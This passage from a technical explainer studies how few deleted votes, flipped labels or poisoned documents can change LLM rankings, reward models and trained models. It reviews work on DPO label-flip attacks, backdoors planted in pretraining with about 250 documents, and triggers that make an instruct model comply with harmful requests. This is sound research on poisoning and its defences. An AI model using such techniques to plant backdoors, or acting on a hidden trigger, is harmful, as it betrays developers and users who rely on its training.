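Changing first place therefore takes at most two deletions. Ruling out a single deletion would require refitting the scores without each of the 57,477 votes in turn, which would take 16 hours at one second per fit. The audit does not report this check. For the top ten and the top twenty, the minimum is exactly one deletion. Deleting a vote in which Google's Gemini Pro beat Mixtral 8x7B moves Mixtral into the top ten, and deleting a different vote changes the top twenty. Changing the top five took three deletions, and changing the top three took 29.

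The number of votes that must be deleted also depends on how the analyst handles ties. An earlier version of the audit discarded ties, leaving 39,716 votes. In that version the other GPT-4 model came first, and the search had to delete nine votes to reverse the order.

### Other rankings

Huang and colleagues ran the same search on several other model rankings and on rankings from two sports. *MT-bench* was the most robust. It is a small set of multi-turn questions, and its 58 judges were mostly graduate students.

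| Data | Votes or games | Deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 30,000 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | about 10,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,069 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

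These rows use human votes or the results of games. When a language model judged the replies, changing which model ranked first took 9 deletions on Chatbot Arena and 40 on MT-bench. Across values of $k$, rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less sensitive than those based on a language model's judgments.

Deleting votes at random affects the rankings far less. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of each data set 100 times, and the leader never changed in any data set except Chatbot Arena's human votes. In that data set, where each trial removed about 575 votes, the leader changed in 23 of the 100 trials, which shows that its lead was very narrow.

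### Close scores or careless votes

The audit doesn't give the score gap between the two GPT-4 models. In March 2024, the live site had many more votes than the audited set. It scored GPT-4-1106-preview at 1251 and GPT-4-0125-preview at 1248, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*. A three-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.4%. The site listed both models as joint first with Claude 3 Opus, which scored 1253.

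To test whether narrow margins make the ranking fragile, Huang and colleagues removed the leader's closest rival and all its votes. The search then had to delete 38 votes to change first place, instead of 2. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, it had to delete 63. The remaining votes came from the same website and the same kind of voter, so this is good evidence that so few deletions were enough because the top two models were so close. But 63 votes are only 0.1% of the data, far below MT-bench's 2.7%, so something besides the closest rivals must matter too.

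One possible cause is careless voting. GPT-4-0125-preview unexpectedly lost both of the decisive votes. One voter preferred a reply by Vicuna-13b, a small model ranked 22nd, about packaging Python code. Another preferred a list of C++ project ideas by StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 45th. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of replies to GPT-5.1, it chose GPT-4's reply each time and rated the pairs easy to tell apart. In MIT News' *Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

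The upsets among the deleted votes are weak evidence that bad votes cause the fragility. The search picks out upsets because they have the most influence, and it would do so even if every voter had been careful and sincere. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changes the top team, even though no one votes on who won a game.

MT-bench also leaves the question open, because its judges were more expert and its questions better designed, but its leader was also further ahead. Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 63% of its matches against second-placed Claude-v1, compared with 55% for the leader on Chatbot Arena. Having experts judge the Chatbot Arena replies again would have tested vote quality directly, but the audit didn't include this.

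The slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data reverses it. Every model ranking in the table except MT-bench fails this test. But the rule is strict enough to also reject the faultless regression in the previous section, where deleting 0.4% of the data could reverse a statistically significant estimate. For someone choosing a model, it hardly matters if two nearly equal versions of GPT-4 swap places, but it would be a mistake to treat first place as proof that a model is better than its closest rival.

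By August 2026 the site's text ranking had grown to more than 7.9 million votes for 394 models, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), and it still used the Bradley–Terry model. The site now publishes a range of plausible ranks for each model. LMArena, which runs the site, has changed the ranking code to reweight the data for models with few votes.

More votes overall don't necessarily make first place more secure, because new models keep arriving with few votes. In the text ranking for the last week of November, listed in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 ± 10 points from only 4,255 votes, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 1520 ± 5. If the leader won two-thirds of its votes, and we ignore the reweighting, the calculation used earlier implies that deleting about 76 of its wins over close rivals, around 0.001% of all votes on the site, would erase the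 lead.

### The same formula inside a reward model

Developers also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train *reward models*, neural networks that score a language model's responses during that model's training. A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the network so that $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$ is high when people preferred $y$ to $y'$. DPO uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

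Chatbot Arena's ranking is far simpler than a neural reward model. Its data determine one score per language model, and anyone can recompute those scores exactly in moments. A reward model has millions or billions of parameters and must score responses it has never seen, so one preference pair can affect its scores for unrelated prompts. Deleting two votes changed Chatbot Arena's leader, but because of these differences, that result gives no estimate of how many preference pairs a reward model depends on.

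Experiments on reward models and DPO have mostly changed labels instead of deleting pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a standard set of preference pairs and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's reward margin, the average amount by which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Halving the larger model's margin took 33%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the scores increasingly followed the length of the response.

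Random errors do more visible harm to DPO on safety data. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels in a training set of about 30,000 safety comparisons. Every method got worse as more labels were flipped, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

Training can partly compensate for unreliable comparisons. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons and reduced the weight of pairs that looked unreliable. Pairs with flipped labels lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as correct ones. Even with 30% of the labels flipped, the model won 55% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels.

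### Labels that an attacker chooses

An attacker who can choose which pairs to corrupt needs far fewer. According to *SAFER* (2025), Wu and colleagues (2024) manipulated preference-trained models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, and Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors through DPO by inserting poisoned pairs that made up 0.5% of the data. For Olmo 3's 259,922 preference pairs, those shares would be about 780 flipped labels or 1,300 inserted pairs. Steering a model towards a chosen behaviour is a different goal from halving its reward margin, so the 0.3% is not directly comparable with the 16% and 33% for random swaps.

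*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned a larger share of the data, 10% of the pairs, to make a model disparage AI whenever the topic came up. Before DPO, the two models tested assigned the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative in 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned pairs, and after DPO they did so in 98.7% and 99.6%. These percentages come from pairs used in training, so they don't measure how often the behaviour appears on new prompts. One of the models also gained 18 percentage points on a test of helpfulness, so a developer looking only at that test would have seen an improvement.

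Part of the attacker's advantage has a simple mathematical explanation. Write $u$ for the score difference that goes into the sigmoid. The loss on a correctly labelled pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and flipping the label changes it to

$$-\log\sigma(-u)=-\log\sigma(u)+u.$$

The flip adds exactly $u$ to the loss. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) applies this to log-linear DPO, a simplified version in which $u$ is a linear function of the parameters. Each flip then shifts the gradient by a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the current parameters, so an attacker can compute all the vectors before training and look for a small set that adds up to the desired change in the gradient. Reversing an Arena vote also shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, pushing one model's score up and the other's down. In a neural network, $u$ is not linear in the parameters, so the vectors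 change during training and the attacker's calculation is only approximate.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) develops versions of DPO intended to withstand a fixed number of such flips. Attacks that insert new pairs may be harder to scale up. Nika and colleagues (2025), as cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, found that the number of inserted pairs needed to mislead training grows in proportion to the size of the data set.

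## A model with more parameters than training examples

The guarantees for least squares hold only when there are more observations than coefficients and the inputs vary by a reasonable amount in every direction. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, and they learn some behaviours from kinds of input that rarely occur. Rare inputs make even a two-parameter model sensitive to small changes in its training data.

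Suppose a linear model is trained on 10,000 examples with a common feature and 5 others with a rare feature, all labelled +1. Least squares fits the average label of each group, so the model predicts +1 for both. If someone relabels three of the five rare examples as −1, the rare group's average becomes (2 − 3)/5 = −0.2, and the model predicts a negative label for every new input with the rare feature. This takes three changed labels, or 0.03% of the data, and would still take three with ten million common examples.

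The insertion count is 6, because five added negative examples only produce a tie. Deleting examples can't turn the prediction negative. Once the five rare examples are gone, the data no longer determines the rare feature's coefficient, and the usual choice is the smallest value that fits, which is zero.

In practice the two kinds of input would probably be somewhat similar. Suppose their similarity is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If all five rare examples are deleted, the model that fits the other 10,000 with the smallest coefficients predicts 0.3 for a rare input, which is still positive. Relabelling three of the five gives −0.2 as before, because two coefficients are enough to fit each group's average separately. Similar examples elsewhere in the data therefore protect against deletion but not against relabelling.

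### Fitting every label exactly

The same thing happens in a model that can fit any set of labels. A *kernel* is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, $k(x)$ the list of similarities between a new input $x$ and each training input, and $y$ the list of labels. If $K$ has an inverse, the function

$$f(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

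passes exactly through every training label. Many other functions do too, but this one has the smallest norm, which roughly means that it is the smoothest. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error*, use it to study neural networks, because training an infinitely wide network by gradient descent amounts to fitting such a function with a particular kernel.

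At a training input $x_i$, the list $k(x_i)$ is a column of $K$, so multiplying it by $K^{-1}y$ returns $y_i$. If someone changes label $i$ by $\delta$, the prediction at $x_i$ changes by exactly $\delta$, and the predictions at all other training inputs do not change. Relabelling one example therefore always reverses the prediction for that example, however many similar examples have a different label. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability* (2020) shows that, among the functions that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest norm also has the best bound on its sensitivity to leaving out one example. When a label is changed, refitting this function still gives the new label as its prediction, as it does for any model that fits its training data exactly.

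Deletion takes more work. In a regression, the prediction error at a deleted point is the residual divided by one minus the leverage. Here every residual is 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. The influence function doesn't help either, because the loss on a perfectly fitted example has zero gradient. Bachmann and colleagues add a small penalty on the norm and let it shrink to zero, as *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) had done for linear regression. If $f_{-i}$ is the model trained without example $i$, the result is

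$$y_i-f_{-i}(x_i)=\frac{(K^{-1}y)_i}{(K^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

There is also a direct argument. If we replace the label $y_i$ with $f_{-i}(x_i)$ and train on all $n$ examples, we get $f_{-i}$ again, because it already fits every label and no function with a smaller norm does. Since $f_{-i}$ puts no weight on example $i$, entry $i$ of $K^{-1}$ times the new labels is zero. The new labels differ from $y$ only in entry $i$, which is lower by the error $y_i - f_{-i}(x_i)$, so $(K^{-1}y)_i - (y_i - f_{-i}(x_i))(K^{-1})_{ii} = 0$.

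Now take five rare examples, all labelled +1, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and to a new input of the same kind, and a similarity of 0 to everything else. The formula for $f$ gives these predictions for the new input:

| Change to the five examples | Prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.98 |
| Delete one | 0.97 |
| Delete four | 0.90 |
| Delete all five | 0 |
| Relabel two | 0.20 |
| Relabel three | −0.20 |

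Deleting the five examples one at a time barely changes the model's behaviour until the last one is gone, whereas if some are relabelled, the model follows whichever label most of the five have. The other training examples don't affect this, whether there are ten thousand of them or ten million.

### Memorising rare examples

One might hope that a well-trained network would not depend on single examples like this. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that an accurate one often has to. He defines how far a training procedure has memorised the label of example $i$ as

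$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h_{-i}(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $h$ is a model trained on all the data, $h_{-i}$ is one trained without example $i$, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. A value near 1 means that the model almost always gets the example right after training on it and almost never does otherwise. The removal count for the prediction on that example is then 1.

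Average memorisation over the training set equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets all its training images right and 75% of new ones therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.25. Bachmann and colleagues found a matching pattern in infinitely wide networks, where the error on left-out training images closely tracked the error on new images in two standard image collections.

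Feldman's argument starts from the observation that real data have a long tail. Photographs of birds, for example, cover many species, poses and backgrounds, and most of the combinations are rare. A training set of $n$ examples will therefore contain many that are the only one of their kind. Learning the label of such an example improves accuracy on future inputs if its kind makes up around $1/n$ of all data, but is almost useless if the kind is much rarer. One example isn't enough to determine which case applies, so a learner can only get the benefit by memorising the useless examples as well.

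He calculates how much not doing so increases the error for 50,000 kinds of input and $n = 50{,}000$ examples, with the $i$-th most common kind having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of these adds at least $0.47/n$ to the expected error, and failing to fit all of them adds about 7 percentage points. For comparison, the best achievable error with ten classes is about 15%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised examples also help with new inputs that combine several rare features.

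In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation in real image classifiers. Leaving out each example in turn and retraining would take millions of runs for a data set of 50,000, so they instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each photograph, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

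They also looked for test photographs that depended heavily on a memorised training photograph. They counted a pair if the training photograph raised the chance of a correct answer on the test photograph by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,462 such test photographs, 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended this heavily on only one training photograph. In most pairs the two pictures were visibly alike.

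A rise of 15 points is not a reversal, so not all of these test photographs have a removal count of 1. The scores also come from models trained on 70% of the data, where each photograph has fewer near-duplicates that could replace it. But the result shows that models also depend on single examples for inputs outside the training set, as Feldman predicted.

The kernel formulas explain why one label can matter so much, but their numbers don't apply to a working network. To save compute, Feldman and Zhang tried training the network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This method failed completely to detect memorised examples, so most of the memorisation must happen in the deeper layers, where the network forms its own features, and a kernel fixed in advance has no such layers.

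### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Another approach is to study the training algorithm. *Stochastic gradient descent* repeatedly takes one training example or a small batch and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the loss on it. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) bounded how much a model trained this way can depend on any one example.

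They imagine two runs with the same starting point and the same random choices, on data sets that differ in a single example. At each step the algorithm picks that example with probability $1/n$. If no gradient is larger than $L$, a step of size $\alpha_t$ on the differing example can push the two sets of parameters apart by at most $2\alpha_tL$. On all other steps the runs use the same example, and if the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, the gap does not grow. Adding up the expected increases over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ gives a bound on the difference in expected loss on any test input:

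$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

The bound grows with every step. With 10,000 examples, $L=1$, steps of 0.01 and ten passes through the data, it is 0.2. Replacing $k$ examples one at a time multiplies the bound by $k$, so five replacements raise it to 1, which is uninformative if the loss runs from 0 to 1. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, the two runs keep moving back towards each other, and the bound is $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts.

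Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the gap can widen even when both runs use the same example. If $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes, each step can multiply the gap by up to $1+\alpha_t\beta$. Hardt and colleagues control this by assuming that the step size shrinks at least as fast as $c/t$. Training usually takes many steps before it first reaches the differing example, and by then the steps are small. If we write $a$ for $\beta c/(\beta c+1)$, the bound for losses between 0 and 1 is

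$$\frac{(2cL^2)^{1-a}\,T^{a}}{a\,(n-1)}.$$

With the same 10,000 examples and 100,000 steps, and with $c$, $L$ and $\beta$ all equal to 1, the bound for a single change is 0.09, and twelve changes raise it above 1. If $\beta$ is 9 instead, the bound for a single change is 3.8. As $\beta c$ increases, the expression approaches $T/n$, the number of passes through the data, which is uninformative after one full pass. Weight decay, dropout and limits on gradient size all reduce the bound, but the step sizes remain a problem because language-model developers don't normally shrink them as fast as $c/t$.

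A better proof could not make this kind of bound small for a network that memorises. The bound has to hold for every data set and every test input, including memorised examples. Removing a memorised example from the training set sharply increases the loss on that example, and the bound must be at least as large as that increase.

Hardt and colleagues derived the bound mainly to show that average performance on new data will be close to performance on the training data. That is a weaker property, and it can still hold when a rare behaviour reverses. In the two-feature example, relabelling three examples reverses the prediction for every input with the rare feature, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points if new inputs have the same mix as the training data.

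### The best possible error under targeted poisoning

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies how well any learner could do against an adversary who sees the training set and one test input, then replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples to make the learner get that input wrong. The answer depends on the *VC dimension* $d$ of the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs to which those classifiers can assign every possible combination of labels.

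If some classifier in the set makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error is of order $d\varepsilon$. The factor $d$ arises because an adversary can concentrate its changes. If the data is split evenly into $d$ unrelated groups, each group has $n/d$ examples, and an adversary who knows the test input's group can make all $\varepsilon n$ changes there, corrupting a share $d\varepsilon$ of it. The five rare examples fit this pattern. If all 10,005 examples came in groups of five, there would be 2,001 groups, three changes would be about 0.0003 of the data, and $d\varepsilon$ would be 0.6, the share of one group that the adversary relabels.

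An adversary can do more damage when the labels are noisy. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that when no classifier is perfect (the "agnostic" case), the adversary can add an error of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic factors and a maximum of 1. The square root already appears with a single group, where the learner has to guess the next toss of a biased coin after seeing many earlier tosses. A good learner must switch from mostly guessing tails to mostly guessing heads as the coin's chance of heads rises from $\frac12-\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\frac12+\sqrt\varepsilon$. That range contains about $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ intervals of width $2\varepsilon$, so in at least one of them the learner's chance of guessing heads must change by around $\sqrt\varepsilon$. An adversary who can alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the tosses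 can make the coin's chance of heads appear to be at either end of that interval, and picks the end that makes the learner more likely to be wrong.

The learner has to randomise to achieve this rate. Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attack can make a deterministic learner's error at least twice that of the best classifier, so the learner's error can be close to 1 when the labels are nearly random. Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, favouring those with low training error, a technique from differential privacy.

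The table applies both rates to 100 changed examples out of a million, a fraction of 0.0001, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| VC dimension | Error with perfect labels possible | Added error with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |

Guessing at random gives an error of one half, so the last row guarantees nothing. If a network can fit its $n$ training inputs under any labelling, its VC dimension $d$ is at least $n$. Changing one example changes a fraction $\varepsilon = 1/n$ of the data, so $d\varepsilon$ is already at least 1. Image networks come close to fitting any labelling. Feldman notes that they reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even with completely random labels.

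The matching lower bounds describe the worst distribution of data, in which the groups have nothing in common. Real images and sentences share a great deal, so the bounds don't mean that one changed example will ruin every such network. For classifiers with a small VC dimension $d$, the learner that Hanneke and colleagues construct can certify its predictions against about $\varepsilon n$ replaced examples on all but a share of order $d\varepsilon$ of test inputs.

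### Damage that grows by fractional powers

Worst-case rates don't show how quickly a typical model gets worse as bad data accumulate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this for language models. They first proved what should happen if the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum. With a fraction $\varepsilon$ of poisoned data, training minimises

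$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}.$$

To first order, the minimum moves by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the clean loss and $g$ is the gradient of the poison loss at the clean minimum. The influence function comes from the same calculation. But the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a shift proportional to $\varepsilon$ raises it by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the poison by a factor of ten should therefore reduce the increase in clean loss by a factor of a hundred.

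Their pretraining runs did not follow this rule. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, adding conversations in which the assistant replied with gibberish or in French. They measured each model's *perplexity* on clean text, which is higher the worse the model predicts the text, and compared it with that of a model trained in the same way on clean data. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of $\varepsilon$, and the exponent changed with model size and during training.

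One proposed explanation uses a regression model that can be solved exactly. Each example carries information about only one of many coordinates, and its size $U$ has a heavy tail, with the probability of exceeding $t$ equal to $t^{-q}$. The learner cuts off large values at a threshold $\tau$. A higher threshold keeps more of the rare, informative examples but gives each poisoned example more influence, so the best threshold depends on $\varepsilon$, which makes the quadratic rule fail.

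Suppose first that there are only a few examples per coordinate. A single poisoned example then outweighs the clean examples on the same coordinate, so that coordinate's squared error is about $\tau^2$. The share of coordinates with poisoned examples is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the cut-off adds about $\tau^{-q}$, so the total damage is roughly $\tau^{-q}+\varepsilon\tau^2$. The two terms balance at $\tau=\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$, which gives damage of order $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$.

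With plenty of examples per coordinate, the clean ones dilute the poison everywhere. The damage is then roughly $(\tau^{-(q-1)}+\varepsilon\tau)^2$, and the best threshold of $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ makes it of order $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q=2$ and a poisoned fraction of 0.001, again without constants, the results are:

| Setting | Exponent | Damage | Effect of 100 times less poison |
|---|---|---|---|
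| Smooth loss | 2 | 0.000001 | 10,000 times less damage |
| Many examples per coordinate | 2 − 2/2 = 1 | 0.001 | 100 times less damage |
| Few examples per coordinate | 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 | 0.032 | 10 times less damage |

The last column is the most useful because the missing constants cancel. When data are scarce relative to the number of coordinates, filtering out 99% of the poison removes only 90% of the damage. As in the two-feature example, this is because the number of clean examples that bear on the same coordinate matters more than the total.

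The link to real language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping training early acts like the threshold, because training hasn't had time to move the parameters far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. This requires a heavy tail of such directions, for which they found numerical evidence in a model with 168 million parameters. They must also assume that training stops at about the right time for the fractional power to appear. A simpler mechanism could produce some of the same pattern, because early stopping also adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$, and over a limited range the sum of a linear and a quadratic term can look like a power between 1 and 2.

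These results concern the general quality of text prediction. The poisoned conversations contained a trigger, but Halder and colleagues did not measure whether it worked. A model can respond reliably to a trigger and still predict ordinary text well, so these exponents can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples are needed to plant a backdoor like the one other researchers planted with 250 documents.

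### Variation between training runs

Any count measured on a neural network also depends on the randomness of training, and even a small change in the order of the examples can matter. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. One of those images had a high influence score when it came earlier and a much lower score when it came later.

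Suppose a chatbot refuses 52% of harmful test requests on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, and we call the behaviour reversed when the rate is below 50%. About a quarter of runs on the full data will then count as reversed, so a researcher who trains only once could conclude that the behaviour reverses without any deletions. Averaging over several runs, as *Datamodels* did, avoids this error but can require a lot of training. If deleting 20 examples lowers the average refusal rate by one point, it takes about 72 runs with the examples and 72 without them before the difference reaches two standard errors. Few developers could afford to train a large language model 144 times to check one set of 20 examples.

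Panda and colleagues therefore define the influence of a set of examples as how easily someone could tell from the outcome whether training included them. In the simplest case, the outcomes with and without the examples follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the influence is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The 20 deleted examples have an influence of one third, so someone guessing from one model's refusal rate whether its training data included them would be wrong 43% of the time.

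They estimated this distance from a single training run by comparing gradients at each step, and used the estimate to pick out poisoned examples that had shifted the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The method finds suspect examples with little compute, but only retraining can show whether deleting them reverses the behaviour.

An average over many training runs can hide the effect of deleting an example. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and study how deleting an example changes that distribution. In a small regression problem, they found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. They found similar examples among images of handwritten digits and confirmed the effect by retraining. If a safety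 behaviour depended on examples like these, deleting them could leave the average refusal rate unchanged while making some runs much worse. This matters because a developer usually releases the model from just one run.

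## Backdoors planted by 250 documents in pretraining

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so an outsider can add examples to a language model's training data without access to the developer's systems. The danger depends on how the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor grows with the size of the corpus. An attacker who needs a fixed share of the data has to write more text whenever developers train on more. If a fixed number of documents is enough, the attacker's work stays the same while the corpus gets harder to check.

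Until 2025, researchers usually stated the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of them, or 100 million tokens. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be 5.9 billion, more than an outsider could plausibly write. They also tried smaller shares for their most potent attack, which still worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. But they trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share changed together, and they could not tell which of the two mattered.

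### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the best ratio for a fixed amount of computing according to a 2022 study. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which made eight combinations of model size and corpus size. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

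The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, explains that this behaviour is easy to measure and shows up straight after pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals would not show up at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse anything.

Souly and colleagues tested each model on 300 excerpts of ordinary text, once with the trigger at the end and once without, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that the model was as uncertain about each token as if choosing evenly among 50 tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that indicates noticeably degraded text.

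The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of the training data, along with approximate results from Anthropic's charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
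| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but its backdoor was no weaker. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were even closer, at roughly 355 to 460.

The number of poisoned documents a model had trained on also predicted when the backdoor would appear. The 600-million-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether their total training text was half the standard amount, the standard amount or twice that. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models began after about 100 to 125.

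The insertion count for this behaviour is therefore at most 250 at each size tested. The failure with 100 documents doesn't give a lower bound, because fewer might succeed if they were written differently. But it does mean that a filter removing a random 60% of the 250 documents would have prevented the backdoor, since the remaining 100 are too few. The filter would have to remove 80% of 500 documents, or 96% of 2,500.

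The amount of clean text probably matters so little because none of it contains the trigger, just as the 10,000 common examples in the two-feature regression had no effect on the prediction for the rare feature. Model size may also play a part, since larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset some dilution by the extra clean text. Only the runs on half and twice the standard amount of text changed the corpus while keeping the model the same, so they rule out this effect only over a fourfold range of corpus sizes.

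The rule also applies to a specific triggered behaviour, not to the general loss of quality that Halder and colleagues studied. They poisoned a larger fraction of the data than backdoor studies do because they wanted to degrade the whole model.

### Fraction, density and clean training

Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues studied other factors by resuming the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with published intermediate versions. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger, a more orderly change than a collapse into gibberish. They measured this effect by the attack success rate.

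The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5% across runs. Attack success rates were similar after training on the same number of poisoned examples, even though runs with a lower poisoned share had by then trained on far more clean text.

A model's parameters change once per batch, and a batch for Pythia holds 1,024 sequences of text. Souly and colleagues poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the sequences in each poisoned batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate when each poisoned batch had a larger share of poisoned sequences, but the spacing of the batches hardly mattered.

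Souly and colleagues hypothesise that a model has to take a certain number of *sequential gradient steps* on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. Suppose it needs ten. At a density of 10%, ten steps use about 1,000 poisoned examples, while at 50% they use about 5,000. Much of the poison in a dense batch would then be wasted, because it contributes to the same step. If 250 documents are scattered over a whole pretraining run, nearly every one falls in a different batch, so they provide close to 250 separate steps. Souly and colleagues left the hypothesis for future work and expect such dense batches to be unrealistic in a real attack.

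In another test, they trained three checkpoints of Pythia, taken about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and near the end, on batches of only poisoned text. The attack had a high success rate on all three after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no difference here either. But four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned sequences, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the behaviours and models differ, but the number of poisoned samples needed is clearly "near-constant" only for a given way of training.

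Souly and colleagues also continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. Three models that had started close to 100% lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, but three cases were too few for them to say why.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests, to comply when a request contained the trigger. They increased the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. At every size, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

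They summarised the results with a formula for the attack success rate, where $n$ is the size of the data set and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

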